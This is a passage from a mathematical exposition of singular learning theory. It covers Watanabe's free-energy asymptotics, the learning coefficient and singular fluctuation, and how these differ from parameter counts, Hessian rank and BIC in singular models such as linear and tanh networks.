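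E[F_n] ≤ n L(w0) − log ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

Noise can therefore only lower the average free energy below the heuristic's value. What remains is to find out by how much.

For a normal distribution in d dimensions with unknown mean w, unit variances and true mean zero, we can work this out exactly. Writing x̄ for the sample mean, K_n(w) = ½|w|² − w·x̄. Completing the square gives

∫ e^(−nK_n(w)) dw = (2π/n)^(d/2) · e^(n|x̄|²/2).

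The first factor is the answer without noise. In the second, n|x̄|² is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, so its average is d. The noise therefore lowers the free energy by d/2 on average, or by 10 when d = 20, and this amount does not grow with n. Levine notes that regular models in general have a remainder of this form in the limit, a constant minus half a chi-squared variable.

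### Watanabe's repair

We can't complete the square in a singular model, and the noise has to be controlled at every point of a possibly complicated optimal set at once. This is easy for parameters with K much larger than 1/√n. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, uses the fact that the noise in nK_n is at most √n times a random quantity that stays bounded, uniformly over all parameters. When K is much larger than 1/√n, the signal nK exceeds that bound and the parameter contributes almost nothing. Near K = λ/n, however, the signal is only λ, so a bound of order √n is useless and the proof needs noise that shrinks as K does.

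The natural step is to divide the noise by its expected size:

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · ξ_n(w).

This defines ξ_n(w) wherever K(w) is positive. On the optimal set, the expression becomes 0/0. Watanabe names this as one of the two mathematical problems of singular statistics, along with the awkward shape of the near-optimal region.

The problem already shows up in the two-dimensional bowl. Take the normal model above with d = 2, let z1 and z2 be the two coordinates of √n x̄, and write w in polar coordinates (r, θ). Then

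ξ_n = √2 (z1 cos θ + z2 sin θ).

This doesn't depend on r, so ξ_n is constant along any ray into the origin but differs between rays, and it has no single limit at the optimum, w = 0. The polar coordinates that simplified K also solve this problem. They replace the origin with the whole circle r = 0, which has one point for each direction, and the noise ξ_n is well defined on that circle.

Hironaka's theorem makes the same step possible in general, with one extra condition. Watanabe calls it relatively finite variance: there is a constant C such that

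E[f(X,w)²] ≤ C · K(w)

for all w. In resolved coordinates K(g(u)) = u^(2k), which is shorthand for the product u1^(2k1) ⋯ ud^(2kd). The condition says that f² is never much larger than u^(2k) on average, and since f is analytic, this forces f to be divisible by u^k. So f(x,g(u)) = a(x,u) u^k for some function a that is analytic in u, and

ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ (u^k − a(Xi,u)).

For each u, ξ_n(u) is a normalised sum of independent terms with mean zero. This holds on the optimal set as well as off it, without any division by zero, so the central limit theorem applies at every u. Watanabe uses a stronger version that covers all u at once. As n grows, ξ_n converges in distribution to a Gaussian process ξ, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. When the model can represent the truth, ξ has variance 2 at each point of the optimal set, which is the factor of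 2 found above.

The exponent in the evidence is now minus

n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u),

and the substitution t = n u^(2k) turns it into −t + √t ξ_n(u), in which n no longer appears explicitly. The powers of n come from the volume law, applied in the same coordinates:

∫ e^(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) · ∫ du* ∫ t^(λ−1) e^(−t + √t ξ_n(u)) dt.

The measure du* is supported on the part of the resolved optimal set where the largest number of coordinates attain the minimum that defines λ. When ξ_n = 0, the inner integral is Γ(λ), as in the noiseless calculation. With noise, the integral is random but finite, because −t outweighs √t ξ_n(u) for large t. Noise of the same size as the signal therefore changes the constant but not λ or m.

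The product model, with its mean ab, lets us watch this happen at a singularity. Here K = ½a²b² and nK_n = ½n a²b² − √n ab z, with z = √n x̄ a standard normal variable. The exponent depends only on the product ab, and the area of the square [−1,1]² has density 2 log(1/|p|) at the value ab = p. Setting p = s/√n gives

∫ e^(−nK_n) da db ≈ n^(−1/2) ∫ (log n − 2 log|s|) e^(−s²/2 + sz) ds.

For large n the log n inside the bracket dominates, and the integral is approximately √(2π/n) · log n · e^(z²/2). Therefore

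F_n ≈ n L_n(w0) + ½ log n − log log n − ½ log 2π − z²/2,

plus log 4 if the prior is uniform on the square. The noise contributes −z²/2, the same as in a regular model with one parameter. In most singular models the remainder is less tidy, and its limit depends on the whole process ξ.

### The free-energy theorem

The general result is

F_n = n L_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. In fact it converges in distribution. Besides relatively finite variance, the theorem assumes a closed and bounded parameter region with an analytic boundary, a log-likelihood ratio that is analytic in w, and a prior that is a smooth positive function times a non-negative analytic one. Watanabe recounts how the proof grew: a 2001 paper gave the average of F_n for singular models that can represent the truth, the 2009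 book treated F_n as a random variable, and a 2010 paper extended the result to models that cannot represent the truth.

The main text of Lau and colleagues gives the local free energy as nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n with an error of o_p(log log n), meaning an error that becomes negligible next to log log n. This is correct only when m = 1, because for larger m the formula omits a term that is a multiple of log log n. Their appendix restores the term and adds an assumption missing from the main text, that w* is at least as degenerate as every other minimiser in the ball around it. If that assumption failed, the coefficient of log n would come from a more degenerate minimiser in the ball.

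The first term contains the loss at w0, but w0 is unknown, so the Bayesian information criterion uses the best-fitting parameter ŵ instead. In the normal example, nL_n(w0) − nL_n(ŵ) is exactly the ½n|x̄|² that the noise term subtracts, so F_n becomes nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π), with no separate random term. In a singular model the difference is still bounded, but Watanabe warns that it behaves like the maximum of a Gaussian process and can be much larger than d/2. He concludes that replacing w0 with ŵ is not appropriate there.

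The standard way of estimating λ relies on the same substitution as the theorem. Watanabe raises the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n, which flattens the posterior. With t = nβu^(2k), the exponent becomes −t + √(βt) ξ_n(u), so the noise fades as n grows. The average of nL_n under this flattened posterior exceeds nL_n(w0) by λ/β = λ log n to leading order. Lau and colleagues use a local version of this method. Flattening also raises the tolerance from about λ/n to λ log n/n. For λ = 10⁶ and n = 10⁷, the tolerance rises from 0.1 to 1.6.

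### When the variance condition fails

Relatively finite variance holds if the model can represent the truth, or if the truth is regular for the model, so that L has a single quadratic minimum. A neural network trained on real data may satisfy neither condition. Lau and colleagues say of their own experiments on real data that "it is unclear how reasonable it is to assume" relatively finite variance.

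*Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives a one-parameter example of what can go wrong. The data are points in the plane, normally distributed around the origin. The model is also a normal distribution with unit variances, but its mean must lie on the curve (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance from the origin to a point on this curve is 1 + a⁴, so near a = 0 the curve almost exactly follows a circle around the true mean, and the distributions there are all about equally wrong. The excess loss, K = a⁴/2, still has a well-defined volume exponent of ¼.

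The distributions are still different from one another, though, and any particular sample will favour some over others. To leading order,

nK_n(a) ≈ ½n a⁴ − √n a z,

where z is a standard normal variable. The noise is proportional to a, while √K is proportional to a², so near the optimum the noise is far too large for the condition to hold. Minimising over a gives a value of order n^(−1/6), at which nK_n is about −1.5 n^(1/3) |z/2|^(4/3). For n = 10⁶ and z = 1 this lowers the free energy by about 60, while λ log n is 3.5. The volume exponent of K exists and equals ¼, yet it does not govern the growth of F_n. The readings of λ as a volume exponent and as a coefficient in the free energy come apart here.

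The condition also fails when different optimal parameters give different distributions. Suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's two best normal distributions have means +1 and −1. They have the same population loss, but on any given sample one of them fits better. Its nL_n is about √n|z| below the value they would share if the sample mean x̄ were zero, where z is a standard normal variable. On average this difference is 0.8√n, or 80 for n = 10,000. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) covers the general case of finitely many optimal distributions, and its expansion of the average free energy has a term of order √n between the linear and logarithmic terms.

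### From free energy to prediction error

The free energy leads to a law for prediction error through an exact identity. Dividing the evidence for n+1 samples by the evidence for the first n gives the probability that the learner, having seen n samples, assigns to the next one. So F_{n+1} − F_n is the learner's log loss on sample n+1. Let G_n be the expected log loss on a fresh sample after n samples, when the learner predicts by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior. Then

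E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n]

for every n. If we put the free-energy expansion into the right-hand side and ignore the remainder, the linear term contributes L(w0), and log(n+1) − log n is approximately 1/n. This gives

E[G_n] ≈ L(w0) + λ/n − (m−1)/(n log n),

and the last term is negligible next to λ/n for large n. In the normal example with a very wide prior, the calculation is exact, and the expected excess error is (d/2) log(1 + 1/n).

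In general, the remainder cannot be ignored. The theorem shows that it is bounded, but the difference between two bounded quantities can be far larger than λ/n. Even a remainder that tends to zero can be too large to ignore. Suppose E[F_n] contained a term (−1)^n/√n. At n = 10,000 the term has size 0.01, but because its sign alternates, it would change the difference between consecutive values of E[F_n] by about 0.02. For λ = 10, λ/n is only 0.001.

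The expansion determines how the sum of the excess errors grows. Summed over all sample sizes below n, they give E[F_n] − nL(w0), which grows like λ log n. So if n times the excess error approaches a limit, that limit must be λ. Differencing the expansion cannot show that the limit exists, and the 2020 paper on non-unique optima derives its generalisation result by "assuming that" E[G_n] "has an asymptotic expansion".

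Watanabe therefore proves the law without differencing. He computes the prediction error directly from the posterior in resolved coordinates, where t = nK and the density is proportional to t^(λ−1) e^(−t + √t ξ_n(u)). Integration by parts in t shows that the posterior average of nK is λ plus half the average of √t ξ_n(u). The second piece is there because the posterior follows the noise in the sample. Predicting with the posterior average, instead of with a single parameter drawn from the posterior, then reduces the error by half of a variance term. A second integration by parts, this time over the Gaussian process, proves that the two corrections have the same expected value. They cancel, which leaves

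E[G_n] = L(w0) + λ/n + o(1/n),

where o(1/n) is an error that becomes negligible next to 1/n. The size of the remainder is the whole content of the law. Furman and Lau print it as O(1/n), which allows an error as large as λ/n itself, so that the formula as written would hold with any number in place of λ.

Each correction on its own has an expected size of ν/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation, a second coefficient in Watanabe's theory. In the normal example, ν equals d/2, as λ does. With d = 20 and n = 1,000, the expected excess loss is 0.02 for a single parameter drawn from the posterior, twice the λ/n from the noiseless calculation, and 0.01 for the averaged prediction.

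## In what sense does the learning coefficient count parameters?

In the 20-dimensional normal model, the number of parameters d, twice the learning coefficient λ, and twice the singular fluctuation ν all equal 20. Such agreement makes 2λ look like a parameter count, and it is exact in regular models that can represent the truth. In singular models, 2λ may be a fraction, depends on the data as well as the model, and usually differs from 2ν.

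### Where the count is exact

In a regular model the near-optimal set is a small ellipsoid, which gives λ = d/2. Levine writes that "Every parameter costs half a log n", so 2λ is the number of parameters that add this amount to the free energy.

A parameter that has no effect on K adds nothing to the count. For example, if K = w1² on the square [−1,1]², the near-optimal set is a strip of area 4√ε. The second parameter changes the constant but leaves λ at ½.

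The same holds whenever the optimal set is a smooth curve or surface and the loss rises quadratically in every direction across it. We can then choose coordinates in which K = w1² + ⋯ + wr² and the other d − r coordinates do not appear. Carroll calls such a model minimally singular. Here λ = r/2, so 2λ is the number of parameters that are not free. The free ones can be hard to spot in the original coordinates. In the product model with true mean 1, K = ½(ab−1)², and neither a nor b is redundant by itself. But near the hyperbola ab = 1 we can use ab − 1 as one coordinate and the position along the curve as the other. K depends only on the first, so 2λ = 1.

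So 2λ counts directions leading out of the optimal set. *Patterning* (2026) reverses this when it says that λ "measures the effective dimensionality of the set of optimal parameters". If K = w1² in a model with ten parameters, the optimal set has dimension 9 and 2λ is 1.

In a minimally singular model that can represent the truth, r is also the rank of the Fisher information matrix at the optimum. If 2λ equalled this rank in every model, we could compute it with linear algebra.

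### Half a parameter

The rank of the Fisher information can be a poor parameter count even for a model with one parameter. Let x be normal with variance 1 and mean w², and let the true mean be zero. Then K = w⁴/2, and the Fisher information is 4w², which vanishes at w = 0. The rank there is 0, as if the model had no parameters, although changing w changes the predictions. The volume scales as ε^(1/4), so 2λ = ½.

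The rank is still a lower bound. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that at any local minimum of an analytic loss, the rank r of the Hessian is at most 2λ. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It equals the Fisher matrix at an optimum that represents the truth exactly. The proof chooses coordinates u and v in which

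K = |u|² + R(v),

where u has r components and R is a non-negative remainder whose second derivatives vanish at the minimum. Dropping R can only enlarge the near-optimal set, and |u|² alone has coefficient r/2.

We can get a little more out of this decomposition. Coefficients of functions of separate variables add, so 2λ exceeds r by exactly twice the coefficient of R. The two are therefore equal only if R is identically zero, which is the minimally singular case. There is also an upper bound. R cannot begin with cubic terms, because these would make it negative on one side, so its lowest-order terms are of order four or higher. The region R ≤ ε then contains a ball in d − r dimensions whose radius is at least a constant times ε^(1/4), and

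r ≤ 2λ ≤ r + (d−r)/2.

The directions that the rank misses add at most half a parameter each.

For one class of models, the fractions are known exactly. In *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, Kurumadani (2024) considers models with d parameters, where r of them change the log-likelihood to first order and the other d − r affect it only from order m. If these effects are linearly independent in a suitable sense, 2λ = r + (d−r)/m. Kurumadani interprets this as counting each of the r parameters as one and each of the others as 1/m.

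One of Kurumadani's examples is an equal mixture of two binomial distributions with two trials each, whose success probabilities are ½ + θ1 − θ2 and ½ + θ2. The true distribution is a single binomial with probability ½. Changing θ1 shifts the average success probability, which alters the distribution to first order. Changing θ2 moves the two success probabilities in opposite directions, so the average doesn't change and only the spread does, by an amount proportional to θ2². The excess loss is θ1² + 8θ2⁴ plus terms that don't affect the exponent, so 2λ = 1 + ½.

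If we make the tolerance 100 times smaller, the near-optimal range of an ordinary parameter shrinks by a factor of 10, and the range of w in the w⁴ model shrinks by √10, or about 3.2. Two parameters like w together shrink the volume as much as one ordinary parameter does, so w counts as half a parameter. An ordinary parameter adds ½ log n to the free energy, which is 6.9 for a million samples, and half a parameter adds 3.5.

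In the w⁴ model, the samples determine the mean μ = w² to within about 1/√n, as they would in any normal model, so they do not carry only half as much information. But a uniform prior on w corresponds to a density proportional to 1/√μ for the mean, which is infinite at μ = 0. So much prior probability already lies close to the truth that the learner has to narrow the prior less to reach it. With a uniform prior on μ between 0 and 1, the volume is proportional to √ε and 2λ = 1, although the model contains the same distributions. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates preserve λ, but the map from w to w² is not invertible at zero.

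### λ or 2λ?

Kurumadani explicitly uses 2λ as the count, while Carroll calls λ itself the "effective dimension". Carroll adds, in the introduction to the series *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, that this dimension "can be less than half the total number of parameters", which makes sense only if λ takes the place of d/2.

The first full post in the series shows how easily the factor of two goes astray. Carroll wanted to recover the number d1 of non-free parameters in a minimally singular model by comparing the volumes at two tolerances, ε and aε. Since V is proportional to ε^(d1/2), the right formula is

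d1 = 2 · lim log(V(aε)/V(ε)) / log a.

The post originally, and mistakenly, used the quotient of the two logarithms, log V(aε)/log V(ε), in place of the logarithm of the quotient. The quotient of logarithms tends to 1 for every model, so with a = ½ the misprinted formula always gives a dimension of −2.9. A reader worked through the formula, got 2/log a, and asked in the comments whether it was correct. Carroll posted a correction that fixed the logarithm but had λ on the left-hand side and kept the 2 on the right. For K = w² this gives λ = 1, when the true value is ½. The post now has both versions right, with the 2 for d1 and without it for λ.

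A quick way to tell which quantity a text is using is to work out its value for a regular model. If the value is d/2, the quantity is λ, whatever the text calls it.

### The same model, different counts

Unlike the number of parameters, which depends only on the model, the learning coefficient also depends on the true distribution and the prior. Lau and colleagues point out that this dependence on the data distribution is a departure from the regular case.

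For example, in the model with mean w², 2λ = ½ only when the true mean is exactly 0, and 2λ = 1 for any other true mean. When the true mean is 1, K = ½(w²−1)², which is approximately 2(w−1)² near w = 1, so 2λ = 1. The model cannot represent a true mean of −1, so its best parameter in that case is w = 0. The excess loss is then w² + w⁴/2, which again gives 2λ = 1.

In mixture models, the parameter count 2λ rises with the complexity of the true distribution. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, quote a formula for mixtures of Poisson distributions: λ = (3r+H−2)/4, where H is the number of components in the model and r is the number in the true distribution. A four-component model has seven parameters (four rates and three independent proportions). Its 2λ is 2.5 when the true distribution is a single Poisson, then 4, 5.5 and 7 as the number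 of true components rises to four. For a fixed true distribution, each surplus component adds two parameters to the model and ½ to 2λ.

Takio and Suzuki also simulated the smallest case, a two-component model fitted to data from one Poisson distribution. The formula gives λ = 0.75, so the three parameters count as 2λ = 1.5. With 750 samples, three estimation methods gave average estimates of λ from 0.754 to 0.808, well below the λ of 1.5 for a regular three-parameter model.

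A linear network with one hidden layer behaves the same way. With three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, it has 26 weights. If the target is a linear map that the network can represent, the formula that Muta and Imaizumi use gives a 2λ of 6 for a zero target, 14 for a target of rank 1 and 22 for a target of rank 2. Even at rank 2, the highest rank the network can represent, 2λ is four less than the number of weights, because we can insert any invertible 2×2 matrix and its inverse between the layers without changing the output, which gives four free directions.

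The local coefficient can differ between settings of the weights even when the target is the same. Muta and Imaizumi compare three settings that all compute the same rank-1 map exactly. At two of them 2λ is 14, and at the third it is 21. The global coefficient is the smallest local value, so it gives 2λ = 14. A claim about how many effective parameters a trained network has needs to specify the weights and the data distribution as well as the architecture.

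### What counting every parameter costs

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises a model by (d/2) log n. If the true penalty is λ log n, BIC's penalty is too large by (d/2 − λ) log n, an error that grows with the sample size. In the ICLR workshop paper *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao (2026) measured this error in models whose evidence has an exact formula.

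The main model is a linear regression, y = xᵀBθ + noise, with a normal prior on the d coefficients θ. The matrix B is fixed and has rank r, so d − r directions in θ have no effect on the predictions. The exact log evidence contains the term

−½ log det(I + αS_n),

where α is the ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance and S_n is a d×d matrix built from the inputs. As n grows, r eigenvalues of S_n grow in proportion to n and the other d − r stay at zero. Each growing eigenvalue contributes −½ log n, so λ = r/2.

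Rao then set d = 6, subtracted the exact log evidence from its BIC approximation, and fitted the slope of this error against log n. The theory predicts a slope of −(6−r)/2. The last column of the table uses r/2 in the penalty instead of d/2.

| Rank r | Predicted slope of BIC error | Measured slope | Slope with λ in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
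| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The agreement is close. Rao's proposition about this error has a plus sign where the simulations and the subtraction in its own proof give a minus. The study also proposes estimating λ as −½ times the slope of the log evidence against log n, which is again off by a factor of two. Once the part of the log evidence that measures fit is removed, the slope is −λ, so the estimator would return λ/2.

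In a second experiment, Rao represented one three-dimensional subspace in two ways, with three columns and with six. The exact log evidences were almost the same, −297.53 and −297.76. BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75, a spurious difference of about 8 in favour of the three-column version. With λ in the penalty, both estimates were −293.80.

That figure is correct, since neither description is better. But the corrected value is no better than the BIC value as an estimate of the evidence itself. For the six-column version, the corrected value is 3.96 too high and the BIC value is 3.99 too low. Replacing d/2 with λ fixes the coefficient of log n but still omits the constant terms, which at this sample size are as large as the error the replacement removes.

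All of Rao's models are minimally singular, so the rank would have given the same count as 2λ. The experiments therefore don't test fractional values. Rao also argues that λ depends only on the class of distributions, not on its parametrisation. This is true for these linear changes of description, but the normal model with mean w² is a counterexample to the general claim.

### Three counts where a regular model has one

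A classical statistician can recover d from a model's prediction errors in several ways. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) shows that these can give different numbers in singular models. The Bayes method predicts by averaging over the posterior, while the Gibbs method predicts with a single parameter drawn from it. For models that can represent the truth, the expected excess losses are approximately as follows.

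| | On new data | On the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | λ/n | (λ−2ν)/n |
| Gibbs | (λ+ν)/n | (λ−ν)/n |

For both the Bayes and Gibbs methods, the gap between the error on new data and the error on training data is 2ν/n. In a regular model λ = ν = d/2, so 2n times the Bayes error, n times the gap and n times the Gibbs error all equal d. In a singular model these three quantities are 2λ, 2ν and λ + ν, which generally differ.

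The model with mean w² and true mean zero is simple enough to work out. Put s = √n w². For large n, the posterior density of s is proportional to

s^(−1/2) e^(−s²/2 + sz), for s > 0,

where z is a standard normal variable that carries the noise in the sample. The square of the posterior mean of s, averaged over z, is 2λ, and integration by parts confirms that this is exactly ½. The posterior variance of s, averaged over z, is 2ν. Numerical integration gives 0.35. The Gibbs error corresponds to a count of λ + ν = 0.42. So this one-parameter model has half a parameter by one measure and about a third of a parameter by another.

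The counts can also differ in a regular model if it cannot represent the true distribution. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) shows that the Bayes error is still d/(2n) above the best achievable loss and the gap is still 2ν/n, but ν need not equal d/2. Instead, 2ν = tr(IJ⁻¹), where J is the Hessian of the population loss at the optimum and I is the covariance matrix of the gradient of the loss on one sample. For example, suppose the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, but the data have variance 4. Then J = 1 and I = 4, so 2ν = 4 even though the model has one parameter.

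| Model mean | Truth | d | Hessian rank | 2λ | 2ν | λ+ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | mean 0, variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w | mean 0, variance 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| w² | mean 0, variance 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

This matters in practice because statistical software often reports an "effective number of parameters" alongside the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which Watanabe designed to estimate prediction error from the training data. That number is the sum, over all data points, of the posterior variance of each point's log-likelihood. Plummer (2025), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, stresses that the sum approaches 2ν, so WAIC "estimates a fluctuation coefficient rather than a parameter dimension". Someone who compares the reported number with a theoretical value of 2λ is therefore comparing two different quantities.

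For prediction with the posterior average, the relevant count is 2λ, and Watanabe checked it by simulation. He used a linear network with six inputs, six outputs and three to six hidden units, and the true map had rank 3. Multiplying the theoretical errors by 2n gives counts of 27, 30, 32 and 34 as hidden units are added. The errors measured with 500 samples, averaged over 25 trials, correspond to counts of 28.4, 30.8, 33.0 and 35.0. Each measured count is slightly above the theoretical one, but the number of weights, which doubled from 36 to 72, would have predicted larger errors in every case.

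### Counts from curvature

Neural network researchers have long counted parameters using the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The simplest method counts the positive eigenvalues, which gives the Hessian's rank. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) does this for a linear network with one output, trained to imitate a target network with random weights. With 10 inputs and 3 hidden units, the trained network has 33 weights and its Hessian has 10 positive eigenvalues. Here 2λ is also 10, because the set of optimal weights is smooth near such a target.

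If the network being imitated always outputs zero, the two counts differ. The rank depends on which optimal weights we look at. It is 10 wherever the output weights are not all zero and at most 3 where they are all zero. When every weight in the network is zero, the rank is 0 but 2λ is 3.

A softer version, due to David MacKay, replaces the yes-or-no count with

γ = Σ e_i/(e_i + a),

where the e_i are the eigenvalues and a is a positive cut-off. A direction with curvature far above a counts as nearly one, and a direction with curvature far below a counts as nearly zero. Muta and Imaizumi note that γ is never larger than the rank, so their theorem places it below 2λ as well.

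Unlike 2λ, γ depends on the units of the parameters if a stays fixed. For K = w²/2 and a = 1, the only eigenvalue is 1 and γ = ½. If we reparameterize with w = u/10, the eigenvalue drops to 0.01 and γ to about 0.01, although the model is the same. The rank and 2λ are 1 in both cases.

The rank is also hard to determine in practice, because the computed eigenvalues of real networks tail off gradually towards zero and someone has to decide which to count as zero. Muta and Imaizumi suggest using 2λ as the cut-off for the number of nonzero eigenvalues, since the rank cannot exceed it. They tested this on small networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, at weights chosen so that the output was zero. The estimated 2λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. The results did not clearly support the bound for ReLU units, for which the loss need not be analytic and the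 theorem doesn't apply.

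## Can it be found by counting free directions?

The rank of the Hessian bounds 2λ from below, and the shape of the optimal set bounds it from above. If the parameters can move in k independent directions without leaving the optimal set, then 2λ is at most d − k, the number of remaining directions. In a minimally singular model, d − k equals the rank, so both bounds equal 2λ. But 2λ does not equal d − k in every singular model. It does for products of matrices, if the free directions are counted carefully, but for a small tanh network this formula gives a λ more than eleven times too large.

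### Why the count is an upper bound

Suppose that part of the optimal set is a smooth curve or surface of dimension k. The number c = d − k is its codimension. K is zero on the surface and never negative, so its first derivatives vanish there, and at a small distance r from the surface K is at most Cr² for some constant C. Every point within √(ε/C) of the surface is therefore near-optimal. These points form a tube whose cross-section is a c-dimensional ball, so the tube's volume is proportional to ε^(c/2). V(ε) is at least this large, and so

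λ ≤ c/2.

The highest-dimensional piece of the optimal set has the smallest codimension, so it gives the best bound. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) state the inequality in this form in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*. Levine notes that the inequality implies λ is below d/2 whenever the optimal set has positive dimension.

Symmetries often provide a bound without any calculation. In a ReLU network, the rescaling symmetry gives each hidden unit one free direction. If the network has h hidden units and none of them is switched off, 2λ is at most d − h.

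The bound is exact when the tube fills the near-optimal region up to a constant factor, as it does in minimally singular models. For K = w⁴, the codimension of 1 gives a bound of ½, but the near-optimal region is much wider than the tube, so λ is only ¼.

The count can even rank two minima in the wrong order. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, the first version of the paper on the local learning coefficient, use the example

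K = (w1 − 1)² (w1² + w2²)⁴.

The optimal set consists of the line w1 = 1, which has one free direction, and the isolated point at the origin, which has none. Their codimensions are 1 and 2, so by counting we would expect local coefficients of ½ and 1, with most of the near-optimal volume along the line. But near the origin K is approximately r⁸, where r is the distance from the origin, so the near-optimal region there is a disc of area πε^(1/4) and the local coefficient is ¼. The strip along the entire line has an area of about π√ε, so at ε = 10⁻⁸ the disc is about 100 times larger than the strip.

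### Two valleys that cross

A well-known version of the counting picture concerns points where the optimal set crosses itself. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, describes a model with ten parameters and a one-dimensional valley of constant loss, where the effective dimension is 9. If two such valleys intersect, Skalse writes that "the effective parameter dimension at that point is only 8", because we can move in two directions without changing the function. Skalse calls this summary very rough, and the post's main argument, about generalisation, does not depend on the number.

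We can test the claim by adding eight squares to the cross:

K = a²b² + w1² + ⋯ + w8².

The optimal set consists of the a-axis and the b-axis, which meet at the origin. On the a-axis away from the origin, a² is close to a positive constant, so K is a sum of nine squares and the local coefficient is 4.5. At the origin, the crossing of the axes contributes ½ and the other eight squares contribute 4, which also gives 4.5. So 2λ is 9 both at the origin and along the axes away from it.

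Only the multiplicity changes at the crossing, rising from 1 to 2. The volume near a point in one of the valleys is proportional to ε^4.5, and near the crossing it is proportional to ε^4.5 log(1/ε). Murfet, replying under Skalse's post, quotes the volume law with this logarithm included.

The count of 8 is wrong because the two directions are not free together. K stays at zero if we move from the origin along a or b alone, but rises to x⁴ if we move a distance x along both. An effective dimension of 8 would require K to be zero on the whole (a,b)-plane.

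More valleys through the same point do lower λ. Suppose k different lines in the (a,b)-plane all pass through the origin, and K is the product of the squared distances to them. K then has degree 2k, so the near-optimal region contains a disc around the origin with a radius of order ε^(1/(2k)) and an area of order ε^(1/k). Each line on its own has a strip with an area of order √ε. With two lines the exponents are equal, which produces the logarithm. With three or more lines the neighbourhood of the origin dominates and λ = 1/k. Adding the eight squares gives

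2λ = 8 + 2/k.

This is 9 for two lines, 8⅔ for three and 8.2 for ten. It approaches 8 only as the number of lines goes to infinity.

Even without a lower λ, the logarithm means that in the limit nearly all the near-optimal volume of the cross lies close to the crossing, but it gathers there very slowly. For K = a²b² on the square [−1,1]², the near-optimal area inside the smaller square [−0.1,0.1]² can be found exactly, by the same integral as before. As a share of the total, for ε up to 10⁻⁴, it is

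1 − log 100 / (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

| Tolerance ε | Share of near-optimal area within 0.1 of the crossing on each axis |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 18% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 55% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 76% |
| 10⁻³⁹ | 90% |

The small square makes up 1% of the large one, so the crossing has a disproportionate share of the near-optimal area at every tolerance in the table. But at ε = 10⁻⁴, more than four fifths of that area still lies along the arms.

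The concentration also depends on K being analytic, a point Skalse makes with a different loss. The function K = min(a²,b²) has the same optimal set as the cross but has a kink wherever |a| = |b|. Its near-optimal region consists of two strips of constant width 2√ε. As ε shrinks, the share of this region's area within 0.1 of the crossing approaches 10%, the fraction of the axes' length that lies there. Here λ is ½ and m is 1, so neither reflects the crossing.

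### Matrices whose product is zero

For products of matrices, the codimension gives the exact answer, but the obvious way of counting free directions does not. A linear network with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs multiplies its input by a matrix B and then by a matrix A, so it has 2d² weights. If the target is zero, K is the sum of the squared entries of AB, up to a constant factor and a change in the scale of the inputs.

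The easiest way to make AB zero is to set A to zero and leave B free. This imposes d² conditions and suggests λ = d²/2. Setting B to zero gives the same number.

There is a cheaper way. If B has rank r, its outputs fill only an r-dimensional space, and A needs to vanish only on that space. A d×d matrix of rank r satisfies (d−r)² independent conditions. Making A vanish on an r-dimensional space takes another rd conditions. The total is

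(d−r)² + rd = d² − r(d−r).

At r = 0 and r = d this is d², which covers the two cases where one matrix is zero. The minimum is at r = d/2, where the codimension is ¾d². So for even d the largest piece of the optimal set gives

λ ≤ 3d²/8.

For odd d, the best r is one of the two whole numbers nearest d/2, and the bound is (3d²+1)/8. With d = 100, the network has 20,000 weights. Setting one matrix to zero suggests a λ of 5,000, while the largest piece gives 3,750.

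These smaller values are exact. Aoyagi and Watanabe computed λ for networks with one hidden layer in 2005, and Aoyagi later extended the calculation to any number of layers. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found that Aoyagi's formula simplifies to half the codimension of the optimal set, for every depth, every choice of widths and every target matrix that the network can represent. They call deep linear networks "mildly singular" for this reason. The optimal set has many intersecting pieces of different dimensions, but the intersections do not lower λ any further.

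Finding the largest piece becomes a hard combinatorial problem when there are many layers, and most of the paper is about solving it. One result is that the codimension for a zero target does not depend on the order of the layer widths. Swapping the last two widths of the earlier network, which has three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, raises the number of weights from 26 to 50, but 2λ for a zero target is still 6.

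### A tanh network that learns zero

Replacing the linear units with tanh units makes the count fail badly. Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, considers a network with one input, one output, 128 hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = a1 tanh(b1x) + ⋯ + a128 tanh(b128x).

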